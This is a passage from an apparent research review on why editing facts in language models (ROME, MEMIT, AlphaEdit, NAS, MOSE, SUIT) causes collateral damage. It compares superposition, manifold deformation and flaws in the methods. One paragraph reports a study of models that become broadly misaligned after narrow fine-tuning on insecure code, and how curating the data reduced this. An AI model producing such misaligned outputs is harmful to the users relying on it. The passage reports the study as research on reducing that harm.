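Spelling doesn't explain all of the overlap. In GPT-2 Small, whose first MLP does receive context, the keys for Windows 95 and Windows 2000 have an overlap of 0.61. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated the same whitened dot product in LLaMA-2 and found that the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlap. Related meaning is a natural explanation, since both were American basketball stars, although the researchers describe them as unrelated.

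### Lack of room or related meaning

Two facts can overlap because the model has run out of separate directions, which *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls incidental interference, or because training has placed similar things close together, which it calls structural interference. The days of the week, for example, might share a small set of directions because the model has to represent their order. Making the model wider should reduce incidental interference but won't necessarily reduce structural interference, which may be useful to the model.

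Some lack of room is certain. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so at most 16,384 of them can be perpendicular to one another, and the model surely knows about more subjects than that. But this forces only very small overlaps. A classical result, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review in their survey of the field, gives a lower bound on the worst case. If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, and d is larger than m, then for at least one pair the size of the dot product must be

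√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))) or more

For a million directions in 16,384 dimensions, this comes to just under 0.008. Even a million directions chosen at random would typically overlap by about that much, and the worst pair by roughly 0.06. Crowding on this scale would give a fact thousands of faint overlaps, but it doesn't require any pair to reach 0.6, let alone 0.95.

The heavy tail therefore needs another cause, and similarity is the obvious candidate. Hu and colleagues note that the same pairs stand out in models with different architectures and training data, and that they persist as models grow. Shared spelling or meaning would explain this, whereas an accident of packing would be unlikely to produce the same pairs each time.

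The cause of the overlap affects how the damage could be reduced. A wider layer would remove most of the overlap if it came only from crowding, but may keep it if it comes from similarity. In that case, removing the overlap could reduce the model's ability to generalise. Shi and colleagues describe small trained networks in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another, so that overlap between them is a benefit rather than noise.

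The survey also describes work by Minegishi and colleagues on models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They proposed that strengthening one feature in training also strengthens others that overlap with it. For Gemma-2 2B, they removed the half of a training set closest to toxic features in the model's geometry, and misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57. Removing random examples helped less, which supports the idea that changes spread along overlapping directions. But having a language model choose which examples to remove worked about as well, so closeness in the model's geometry may simply have reflected closeness in meaning.

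### From overlap to collapse

Even if stored facts overlap everywhere, overlap may not be what ruins edited models. In their one editing experiment, Hu and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J repeatedly and tracked the model's confidence in unrelated facts, which fell until the model had forgotten them. Any theory of cumulative damage would predict this. A sharper test would calculate the interference term for each fact and check whether the model forgets the facts with the largest totals first. Hu and colleagues had everything they needed for such a test but did not report one.

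They also write that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends towards infinity, which would be true if every edit pushed a fact in the same direction. But their measurements put the average p at about zero. If the pushes are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of edits. Suppose p is 0.008 in size and all edits are equally large. After 1,000 edits, a fact would have moved by about a quarter of δ if the pushes were random, and by eight times δ if they all had the same direction. Real edits probably fall in between, since the changes they make to values may have something in common. By contrast, a single edit to a subject with the same key moves the fact by the whole of δ.

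So the theory explains severe damage to a few close neighbours and slow drift elsewhere well, but it explains less well the sudden collapse that a single ROME edit can cause, even in a model with no earlier edits. Under the formula, one edit could cause this collapse if δ is enormous, or if the edited key is so short after whitening that p becomes large for many facts. The measured overlaps show no sign of such widespread large p, at least in the first layer, where no listed value exceeds 1.00, and they contain no information about δ.

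Other experiments do connect overlap with damage. Duan and colleagues found failures when two edits shared a subject, which is good evidence that similar keys cause interference. It is weaker evidence for superposition, since the shared subject explains why the keys were similar. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) measured interference between successive edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. Editing performance fell as interference rose, and fell steeply once interference passed a threshold. This is closer to the collapse seen in practice, but it is a correlation, and both interference and performance change as edits accumulate.

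The order of edits provides another check because, according to the formula, swapping two edits changes the final weights if their keys overlap, but not otherwise. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, found this pattern when removing concepts from models one after another. For pairs with high overlap, swapping the order could change the weights by as much as an entire edit. In the same experiments, damage was concentrated on nearby concepts only while the model had spare capacity. When edits were 2.4 times as large in relative terms, damage spread broadly, and proximity no longer predicted which concepts would be damaged.

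An edit can also shift a stored value without making the answer wrong. Yan and colleagues treat p = 0 as a special case and derive a looser condition, under which an unrelated fact survives as long as its whitened dot product with the edited key stays below a bound. The bound is higher when the right answer has a larger lead and lower when the edit writes in a larger value. Small overlaps may therefore do no visible harm for a long time.

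Some overlap is necessary for an edit to work when the subject is reworded. An edit about Slovenia should also work for "Republic of Slovenia", which requires the two keys to overlap. If every pair of distinct keys had p = 0, edits would do no collateral damage, but they would also fail on any new wording that changed the key. Yan and colleagues found that rephrasing a subject usually cut the similarity between keys from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys. So in LLaMA-2, overlap was often too low between different wordings of the same subject and too high between different people.

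### How far researchers accept superposition

In their survey, Shi and colleagues define superposition more strictly than Hu and colleagues do. They require that features have overlapping directions and that a single decoder can read each feature back accurately. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, someone would have to list that many features and recover them all. Measuring p for 128 subjects can't show this, because even GPT-2 Small's keys have 3,072 entries, more than enough for 128 perpendicular directions. The measurements show that keys overlap, but not that a shortage of dimensions causes the overlap.

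The survey says nobody has yet made such a count for a trained network, and it lists as an open question whether superposition describes trained models or is just a useful way to think about them. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows the full set of features in realistic data, as *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) points out. The survey doesn't cite Hu and colleagues. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) does, but says only that they "suggested" that superposition is a primary cause of interference in sequential editing.

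Superposition has a similar standing as an explanation for other phenomena. In toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. In a separate synthetic test, all 1,000 attacks failed once the network was wide enough to give every class its own direction. Shi and colleagues accept that shared directions can cause this vulnerability under controlled conditions, but say it is unresolved how much they contribute in ordinary deep networks. Superposition could also explain why language models improve predictably with width, but the supporting measurements come from the output end of the model, not from the middle layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

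Hu and colleagues suggest separating the overlapping knowledge before editing it, which would also test their theory. The closest experiment in the survey, by Marks, Rager and colleagues, used a classifier that predicted people's professions. Gender predicted the answer perfectly in its training data, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. With Pythia-70M, accuracy on balanced data was 24.4% for the worst-served group. The researchers split the model's activations into learned features, and a person switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. That group's accuracy rose to 76.0%, whereas switching off the same number of random features changed nothing. At least in this case, the unwanted information could be removed while keeping much of what the task needed. But the intervention changed activations as the model ran, not the weights, so it doesn't show that editing weights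 could rewrite one stored fact as cleanly.

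## The case that edits deform the arrangement of related concepts

The overlap coefficient compares facts two at a time, but another geometric explanation of collateral damage concerns whole families of concepts. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. An edit that changes one month's place in the calendar may also move the vectors for other months and deform the ring. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) propose that this kind of deformation is why editing harms a model's other knowledge.

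The overlap account concerns keys, which are inputs to the edited matrix. The subject's key determines p, so p does not depend on the new answer. This account instead concerns the ring of hidden states, which Nishi and colleagues read after the edited layer. They expect the damage to depend on how far the new answer is from the old one, so changing an answer from December to November should do less harm than changing it to July.

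### Why concepts form shapes

Researchers call such a shape a manifold. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the month ring to a symmetry in ordinary text: how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that word vectors learned from statistics with this symmetry take on the matching shape. The shape can survive even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because a hidden variable (presumably the time of year) also governs how months appear with other words.

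The way people organize facts is a poor guide to which ones an edit will damage. In *The Missing Piece in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and measured how well it predicted other facts from the public database Wikidata. Facts close to the edit in the database were not consistently damaged more than distant ones. For instance, after a MEMIT edit that made Ethiopia a member of the European Union, the model no longer named Syria and Iraq as Turkey's neighbours. Wang and colleagues called this a ripple effect in hidden space and made a new map linking each edit to the facts it damaged most. Re-editing the five most damaged facts repaired some of the harm, including the sentence about Turkey. But because the map defines closeness by damage, it can't explain the damage, which would require knowing how the facts were arranged before the edit.

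### A model trained on three rings

Nishi and colleagues invented a world of 2,048 entities and shuffled them into three separate rings. On each ring, eight relations connect an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. A typical fact identifies the entity two steps clockwise from entity 1154 on the first ring. They trained a small two-layer transformer with 24-dimensional hidden states on random walks through these facts.

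The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts and did equally well on facts it had seen only in reverse. It correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in a new way. Plots of its hidden states showed rings, so it had learned the arrangement as well as the individual facts. The three rings then took turns receiving the edit, supplying facts that the editing method used to limit side effects, and serving only as a test.

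To measure deformation, the researchers listed the straight-line distance between every pair of entities' vectors before the edit (D₀) and after it (D\*), and calculated

R = ‖D\* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take four points spaced evenly around a circle. Moving one onto its neighbour gives R = 0.41, and moving it onto the opposite point gives R = 0.5. With 2,048 points, moving just one would barely register, so a high R means that many have moved. R ignores rotation but not size. If every distance doubled, the ring would keep its shape perfectly and R would be 1.

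Correcting a mistake should improve a model. When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly, recall instead fell by about 22 points on all three rings, and accuracy on combined relations fell by about 30. They also replaced correct facts with false ones, making 25 such edits at each distance. An edit that moved the answer by one step cost about 2 points of recall, while a move of two steps cost 67. The other methods followed the same pattern. These are the average changes in recall on the test ring, in percentage points, with R for the false edits:

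| Method | Correction | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | R, 2 steps | R, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 | 21.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

With ROME at one step, R was only 1.8. The paper doesn't state whether its values are ratios or percentages, so it is safest to compare them only with one another. Across models that had received different corrections, R statistically accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss (r² = 0.905).

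That is a strong correlation, but the hidden states come from the second-to-last layer, shortly before the model produces its answer. If they are disrupted for any reason, the answers will be wrong. The relationship also doesn't hold consistently across methods. MEMIT lost 70 points with an R of 7.7, while ROME lost 67 points with an R almost three times as high. And from two steps to four, R hardly rose for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, although recall fell by another 9 to 19 points. Something that R doesn't capture must be adding to the damage.

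### Months and cities in pretrained models

Nishi and colleagues next tried to distort the month ring in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to insert false answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The edits changed the correct answer, September, to August, July or June, which are one, two and three months too early. Each version of the experiment made 36 edits, covering twelve months and three intervals, in batches of four. As the false answers got further from the correct ones, the ring at layer 19 became more distorted, and the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, gradually declined. The ring in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer, also became more distorted as the false answers got further from the correct ones.

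The decline on MMLU-Redux is the best evidence that the effect matters outside the artificial world, but it has another possible explanation. All 36 edits shift the answer by the same amount, so a model could satisfy them by treating "eight" as "seven", without moving any month. And the ring may not be what Llama uses to work out the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 at layer 18, then converting 14 into February. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The same 28 MLP neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Training a similar model to get month sums wrong could therefore damage its general arithmetic, which might lower a reasoning score whatever happens to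 the ring.

It is also unclear what distance along a ring measures. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state smoothly around the ring of weekdays at an early layer. The output changed unevenly, slowly near each day and quickly in between. In almost 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the vectors formed seven clusters with empty space between them. An edit could still disturb the order and spacing of seven separate points. But if months behave the same way, an edit does not slide a concept along a continuous path, and the number of steps around the ring between two answers may not measure how much the model has to change.

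The evidence for other shapes is weaker. Nishi and colleagues used ROME on GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to a new country. The tree formed by countries and their cities was not visible in the model's hidden states, so the researchers measured closeness in those states directly. Moving a city to the farthest country produced an R only about 15% higher on average than moving it to the nearest.

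### Distance or size

A longer move may simply need a larger edit, in which case plain key overlap would predict the same results. ROME moves every other fact by pδ. Squaring these shifts and adding them up over all the keys in C, including the edited one, gives

total squared disturbance = ‖δ‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

In the earlier three-key example, this comes to 1.22‖δ‖², of which the edited fact accounts for ‖δ‖². *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes editing as moving one part of a manifold while holding the rest still, and derives the same expression as the minimum total change that move requires. Its method represents the manifold by the key covariance, so the two geometric accounts use the same mathematics here. Doubling δ doubles the shift in every overlapping fact, whether or not the facts lie on a ring.

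There is good reason to suspect that the size of the edit affects the results of the ring experiments. In their version of ROME, Nishi and colleagues searched for the new value for at least 5 and at most 500 steps, stopping once the model gave the new answer. The model probably already ranks an entity next to the old answer highly, so a short search would be enough. A more distant entity may need many more steps, and with the optimiser they used, 500 steps can move the value up to about a hundred times as far as 5 steps can.

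The sharp jump between one step and two also fits a threshold better than a gradual bend. On a ring of 2,048 entities, four steps cover only 0.2% of the circumference. The real ring folds through many dimensions, so near neighbours may be farther apart than this suggests, but it is still surprising that the second step reduces recall over thirty times as much as the first.

Other experiments link larger edits to more damage. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained six small models on artificial networks of facts and edited the models with ROME. They measured how far each edit moved the subject's vector, which is essentially the length of δ. Larger moves correlated with more damage in five of the six models, at about 0.3 in three and at 0.64 and 0.71 in the other two. The sixth showed no relationship. The ROME edits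 that triggered collapse in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* were also unusually large.

Nishi and colleagues don't report the size of their edits or control for it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by editing one subject toward two false answers, one near the correct answer and one far from it, and continuing the search for the nearer one until both values of δ have the same length. Because the subject's key and every p are the same in both cases, the overlap formula predicts that each of the other facts will move equally far in both. If the distant answer still did more harm, the direction of δ would have to be responsible, as the shattering account implies. If the difference disappeared, the size of the edits would explain the apparent effect of distance. A third edit with a random δ of the same length would show whether the ring matters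 at all. Gupta and colleagues used a similar length-matched random control when they steered hidden states, so the idea is practical.

Both accounts could also be partly right. If the months have overlapping keys, an edit to one moves the values of the others. The overlap would then deform the ring, which would be a convenient place to observe its effect.

### From a toy model to a large one

The small model shows that a single edit can badly damage an arrangement the model had clearly learned, which nobody could have shown so cleanly in Llama. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the model stores so many entities in so little space. If its MLP has the usual fourfold width, its keys have 96 entries for 2,048 entities. By the formula above, a typical edit would then move each of the other facts by roughly 0.1δ, compared with the 0.008δ estimated earlier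 for a million random directions in GPT-J. One ROME edit lowered this model's recall by up to 78 points, but lowered GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score by less than three.

Small artificial models don't always shatter either. In Takahashi and colleagues' experiments, ROME seriously damaged other facts about the edited subject, but more than 99% of the facts that shared only the edited relation survived. Those models had the GPT-2 architecture, which is normally at least 768 dimensions wide, and had to store only 200 entities, with no ring to preserve. Either difference could explain the result. For large models, *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) compared internal representations before and after editing and found gradual, local changes rather than wholesale restructuring. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), however, argues that even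 small edits can cause large distortions in directions where the hidden states normally vary little.

Nishi and colleagues blame the "entangled, compressed nature of factual storage" for the fragility they found, and they suggest rethinking the approach of locating a fact and then editing it. Their explanation is close to the superposition account, since in both, facts share too much of the model for an edit to stay local. But storage can't be the whole explanation. In their comparison, all four methods edited the same trained model, with its facts stored in the same way, and a correction that lowered recall by 22 points with ROME lowered it by only 2 with PMET.

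## The case that the damage comes from the editing method

Since 2024, researchers have traced much of the damage to particular steps in ROME and MEMIT, changed those steps and measured what improved. The repairs worked best against sudden collapse.

### Two keys in one formula

ROME averages a subject's key over many random openings, and its formula uses this averaged key, k̄, throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the released code did something else. In some places it used k̄, and in others it used the raw key k°, which comes from the prompt with no opening:

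Δ = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

When the update uses the same key on both sides of the denominator, the denominator is the squared length of the whitened key, which is always positive. When it uses two different keys, the denominator is the dot product of two whitened keys, which is close to zero if they are nearly perpendicular. Dividing by such a small number makes the whole weight change enormous.

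For the same δ, every other fact moves 1/p times as far as it should, where p is the overlap coefficient between k̄ and k°. An overlap of 0.0025 would multiply the damage by 400, and the edits that triggered collapse in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* were oversized by about that factor. The edit still passes its own test, because Δk° equals v − Wk° exactly, however large Δ is. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) extended the diagnosis, attributing the collapse to a difference between the distributions of the two kinds of key.

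Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as the original paper intended, and their p-ROME uses the raw key everywhere. Both prevented sudden collapse, so the collapse came from mixing the two keys rather than from averaging them. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 97.9% with r-ROME and 62.4% with the original code.

The single-edit collapses that the overlap account explained poorly therefore had a simpler cause, a few incorrect terms in the code, and correcting them prevented the collapses. Gupta and colleagues report that after the correction, performance on other tasks still declines gradually as edits accumulate and the weight changes keep growing, which they call an inherent limitation of ROME.

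### Weights that keep growing

In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this growth in GPT-2 XL. Over a sequence of zsRE edits, the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. Xu and colleagues concluded that each edit adds some noise along with the new fact, and that this noise accumulates. As they set more columns of the weight change to zero, the model's internal representations of other tasks moved back towards their original positions.

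EAC reduces the damage by making each edit smaller. It scores every entry of the new value vector by multiplying the entry by the gradient of the editing loss, keeps only the entries with high scores, and optimises those again with a penalty on their size. With EAC, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B kept over 70% of their general abilities after editing.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* why the growth speeds up. If C is the identity matrix, a ROME edit changes the squared norm of W by a simple amount:

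‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the measurements, both values lengthened as the matrix grew, but the new ones lengthened faster. Each edit enlarged the matrix, and with a larger matrix the search produced longer values, which enlarged the matrix again. This loop makes the matrix's norm grow roughly exponentially, and MEMIT's norms on Llama 3 and GPT-J fit that pattern closely. Limiting the size of each change doesn't break the loop, because each change is added to an old value that is itself growing.

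Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS) breaks it with one extra line of code. The researchers make some trial edits on the original model and record the typical length of the new values. NAS then rescales every new value to that length without changing its direction. Once the old values are that long on average, the matrix stops growing.

Liu and colleagues then made all 20,877 CounterFact edits one at a time. With earlier editors, scores on a set of language tasks fell almost to zero within about 4,000 edits. A model edited with NAS could still do the tasks after all the edits, although it had become noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. Single edits worked about as well with NAS as without it, so NAS did not preserve these abilities by weakening the edits.

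But how much NAS helped depended on the editor. With NAS, MEMIT collapsed after about 1,500 edits instead of 400, as did PRUNE, a method that limits how much accumulated edits disturb the weights. RECT, which restricts each update to its more important entries, collapsed after about 1,400 edits instead of 400. Of the four editors tested, only AlphaEdit, which lasted about 4,000 edits without NAS, got through the whole dataset with it. Something other than runaway growth must therefore have contributed to the other three collapses.

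The group behind EAC later fixed the norm exactly. Its method, MOSE, multiplies the old weights by a matrix R instead of adding a change to them, so that W becomes RW. R is orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect vectors but can't change their lengths. This leaves the norm of W unchanged, along with its condition number, the ratio between the most and least that W stretches a vector (ignoring directions it removes altogether). With the old keys in K₀, the new keys in K₁ and their wanted values in V₁, MOSE chooses the R that minimises

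λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

The first term protects old outputs and the second writes the new facts. MOSE solves this problem exactly with a singular value decomposition. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that after 4,000 edits with MOSE, Llama 3 8B had an efficacy of 98.9% and a locality of 89.7%, compared with 90.2% and 78.3% with AlphaEdit. Across their experiments, models edited with MOSE kept 95.7% of their general abilities.

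A stable norm can't be the whole reason for these results. Xu and colleagues demonstrate the stability with random orthogonal matrices, which also leave the norm and condition number unchanged but would scramble the layer's output for every fact. So MOSE needs the first term of its objective to protect what the model knows. Runaway norms explain collapse well, but changes in the norm are a poor measure of damage to particular facts. Fine-tuning barely altered the norm in the EAC experiments, yet in the original ROME tests one fine-tuning edit nearly halved GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score.

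### Directions that other facts use

MEMIT allows some damage to old facts in order to improve the edit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed *AlphaEdit* to avoid this trade-off by using null-space projection.

Let K₀ be the matrix of keys to protect. A change Δ to the weights W preserves the values of these keys if ΔK₀ = 0, because then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. AlphaEdit finds such changes by computing the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the protected keys' components are along it. It collects the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û and forms P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps only its part in those directions. The protected keys have no part there, so PK₀ = 0, and the change ΔP leaves their values unchanged for any Δ.

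AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term makes the new edits, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys K_p of earlier edits. For the first edit to a model, with a single key k and a wanted change δ, the solution is

ΔP = δ(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

Multiplying this by another key k′ shows how far that fact moves. As a fraction of the edited fact's own movement, it is

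(kᵀPk′) / (kᵀPk)

This is the overlap coefficient with P in place of C⁻¹. AlphaEdit makes it zero for every protected key, but not for keys outside the protected set. For another fact about the same subject, the coefficient stays close to 1, which helps explain AlphaEdit's losses on such facts in FINE-KED.

The three keys used earlier, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), show how protecting one fact can increase the harm to another. If AlphaEdit edits the first fact and protects the second, the only unused direction is (0.8, −0.6). The second fact then doesn't move, but the third moves by −0.75 times the edit. ROME's formula spread the harm more evenly, moving the second by 0.37 times the edit and the third by −0.29. If AlphaEdit protects both facts, no unused direction remains, so P is zero and the edit is impossible.

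In real models, the protected keys could easily use every direction to some extent, leaving no room for edits that don't affect them. Fang and colleagues take these keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, while a key in GPT-J has only 16,384 entries. AlphaEdit therefore treats any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. This makes room for edits, but the protection is only approximate because the protected keys do use the corresponding directions slightly.

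AlphaEdit still performed much better than MEMIT, with an efficacy of 98.9% compared with 65.7% after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on six general tests had not fallen after 3,000 edits. The collapse near 4,000 edits occurred in the NAS experiments, which used a harder schedule where each fact was a separate update.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *MuEdit* what happens when there is more to protect. They edited models on several domains in turn, such as factual knowledge, safety-related behaviour and sentiment classification, and found that later domains often erased earlier edits. How much they erased depended strongly on which domains followed each other. Each domain has its own protected keys, and an edit that respects two domains can use only the directions that both leave free. Their Conflict Index measures how much room this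 costs:

1 − (number of directions free in both domains) / (number free in the more crowded domain)

Suppose keys have ten entries and each of two domains uses four directions. If both domains use the same four, six directions remain free and the index is 0. If they share none, two remain free and the index is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

MuEdit orders the domains so that neighbours conflict as little as possible. When two domains conflict too much, it compresses the protected keys of one of them by dropping their weakest directions. Final editing performance improved across five domains and three models. However, reordering does not change which directions all the domains together leave free, and compression makes room by giving up some protection. By default, the version for domains that arrive one at a time protects only the two preceding domains. MuEdit therefore manages a shortage of room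 without removing it, as the storage account would predict.

### Features irrelevant to the edit

AlphaEdit restricts the weight change but uses the key and value vectors that MEMIT calculates. *SUIT* restricts those vectors as well. Part of a subject's key is specific to that subject, and part reflects features it shares with many others, such as being a proper noun. An edit that acts through the shared part can affect all of those subjects.

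To find the part that different subjects' keys share, the SUIT researchers collected keys for 10,000 subjects and identified the few directions in which these keys were jointly strongest. They then removed those directions from each edit's key. The removed directions accounted for 40% of the keys' total squared length in Llama 3 and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5.

SUIT also simplifies the value by changing the hidden state along only two directions, whereas MEMIT's search can use any of thousands. One direction mainly makes the new answer more likely and the other mainly makes the old one less likely, and SUIT roughly swaps the hidden state's amounts along them. In Llama 3, most of the change that the usual search finds was unnecessary. The part along these two directions made up only 24% of its squared length, yet that part alone gave the new answer a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for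 the other 76%.

Much of the damage did come through shared features. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, they accounted for 68% of the effect of MEMIT's weight change (measured by squared length) and 81% of AlphaEdit's, but only 2% of SUIT's. The researchers also edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3, one at a time, and checked neighbouring questions that the model had answered correctly before. It still answered 71.9% of them correctly after SUIT and 16.5% after AlphaEdit. SUIT's efficacy was also slightly higher than AlphaEdit's, at 99.6%.

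These results support both sides of the dispute. The overlap account correctly predicts that damage spreads through what keys have in common, but SUIT shows that an edit can succeed without most of that common part. However, removing too many shared directions starts to weaken the edit, and even at the best setting, Llama 3 lost 28% of the neighbouring answers.

### The wrong layer

ROME uses causal tracing to choose one layer, then edits that layer for every fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that edits can also succeed in layers that are not the main store of the fact, because new information in one layer can override the information another layer retrieves. High efficacy therefore doesn't show that an edit is in the right place.

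In *WilKE* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues, who also wrote *Knowledge in Superposition*, blamed much of the damage on editing the same layer for every fact. They edited a fact, edited it back to the original answer, and compared the weights with the originals. A perfect editor would leave no difference. Over 1,024 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the difference grew slowly, with sudden jumps at certain facts. Those facts caused a jump wherever they came in the sequence, even as the first edit to a fresh model. Most of them were the same in both models.

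When Hu and colleagues edited some of these facts in other layers, the weights changed much less. They concluded that the usual layer doesn't detect the relevant pattern for every fact. WilKE therefore chooses a layer for each fact, and its overall scores averaged 46% higher than those of existing methods on GPT-2 XL and 68% higher on GPT-J.

The repair in r-ROME gives a better explanation for the jumps, because it removed such jumps without moving the edit to another layer. Changing layers may have helped only because the averaged and raw keys are more alike in other layers, though neither paper tests this. The choice of layer can still matter for other reasons. MOSE, for example, worked better when it chose a layer for each edit than when it used ROME's layer. When Hu and colleagues left out the facts that caused jumps, the weights kept drifting and the models kept declining, so neither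 explanation of the jumps accounts for the slow damage.

### Attention to the edited subject

An edit can disturb a fact whose key doesn't overlap with the edited fact's key. When a prompt mentions the edited subject, attention heads in later layers can copy the new value from that mention into the answer to a different question. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J may give the tower's colour as "New York". It may also place the Pyramids in New York if the prompt mentions the tower first. CounterFact+ detects the second kind of error.

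A single ROME edit badly damages GPT-J's other knowledge about the edited subject. On questions about the subject's other properties, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one 79.7% of the time before editing and 11.9% afterward.

To find out where the errors arise, Wang and colleagues copied internal outputs from the edited model into the original one, six layers at a time. They used prompts that mention the edited subject and then ask about a neighbour. The edit lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.3 percentage points. Copying the outputs of MLP layers near the edit reproduced up to 4.6 points of this loss, and copying attention outputs from higher layers reproduced up to 3.7. Restoring the original attention weights in ten layers of the edited model cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54% on one kind of question and 90% on the other.

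The repair adds a penalty to the search for the new value when a head attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, efficacy stayed at 99.8%, and the score on other properties of the subject rose from 11.9% to 27.8%. On Llama 3 8B, that score rose from 29.4% to 47.7%, compared with 92.7% before editing. Excess attention to the subject is therefore a cause of the damage, but this penalty recovers only part of the loss.

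In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that this excess attention is how ROME and MEMIT edits work, not a side effect. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that switches off some of the weights in an edited layer. The training aimed to restore the original answers while removing as few weights as possible.

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the layer's weights and made the original answer more probable than the inserted one again for 83% of the training edits and 82% of new ones. Across three models and both methods, masks reversed between 68% and 82% of new edits. They removed the extra attention signal in later layers but left most MLP contributions about the same. With the mask kept on during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

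Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact without erasing it. This would help explain why edits often fail to propagate, since the other information stored in the model about the subject would still fit the old fact. It would also mean that ROME does not rewrite a memory in the way its formula suggests, at least for most facts.

The claim that edits need the excess attention is less certain. Wang and colleagues restrained the excess attention with almost no loss of efficacy, so an edit can apparently succeed with less of it. Shared features could also explain why one mask works on so many edits. If the keys of different subjects have a large common part, ROME will change many of the same weights each time, and removing those weights will weaken many edits at once. The mask also only partly restores the model. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts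 text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits and fell only to 25.7 with the mask.

### Later failure or no failure

Repairs to the editing method have improved the edits themselves much more than they have reduced the damage to neighbouring facts. On CounterFact's neighbourhood score, the unedited GPT-J gets about 83 per cent, and chance is 50 per cent.

| Repair | Compared with | Edits | Without the repair | With the repair |
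|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-ROME | ROME | 5,000 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| AlphaEdit | MEMIT | 2,000 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| NAS | AlphaEdit | 20,877 | 54.7 | 60.8 |

Efficacy with these repairs was between 98% and 100%, far from collapse, but the r-ROME and NAS models had lost more than two-thirds of their margin over chance on neighbouring facts. Reported locality was much better for MOSE, though it was tested on other models and after fewer edits than NAS.

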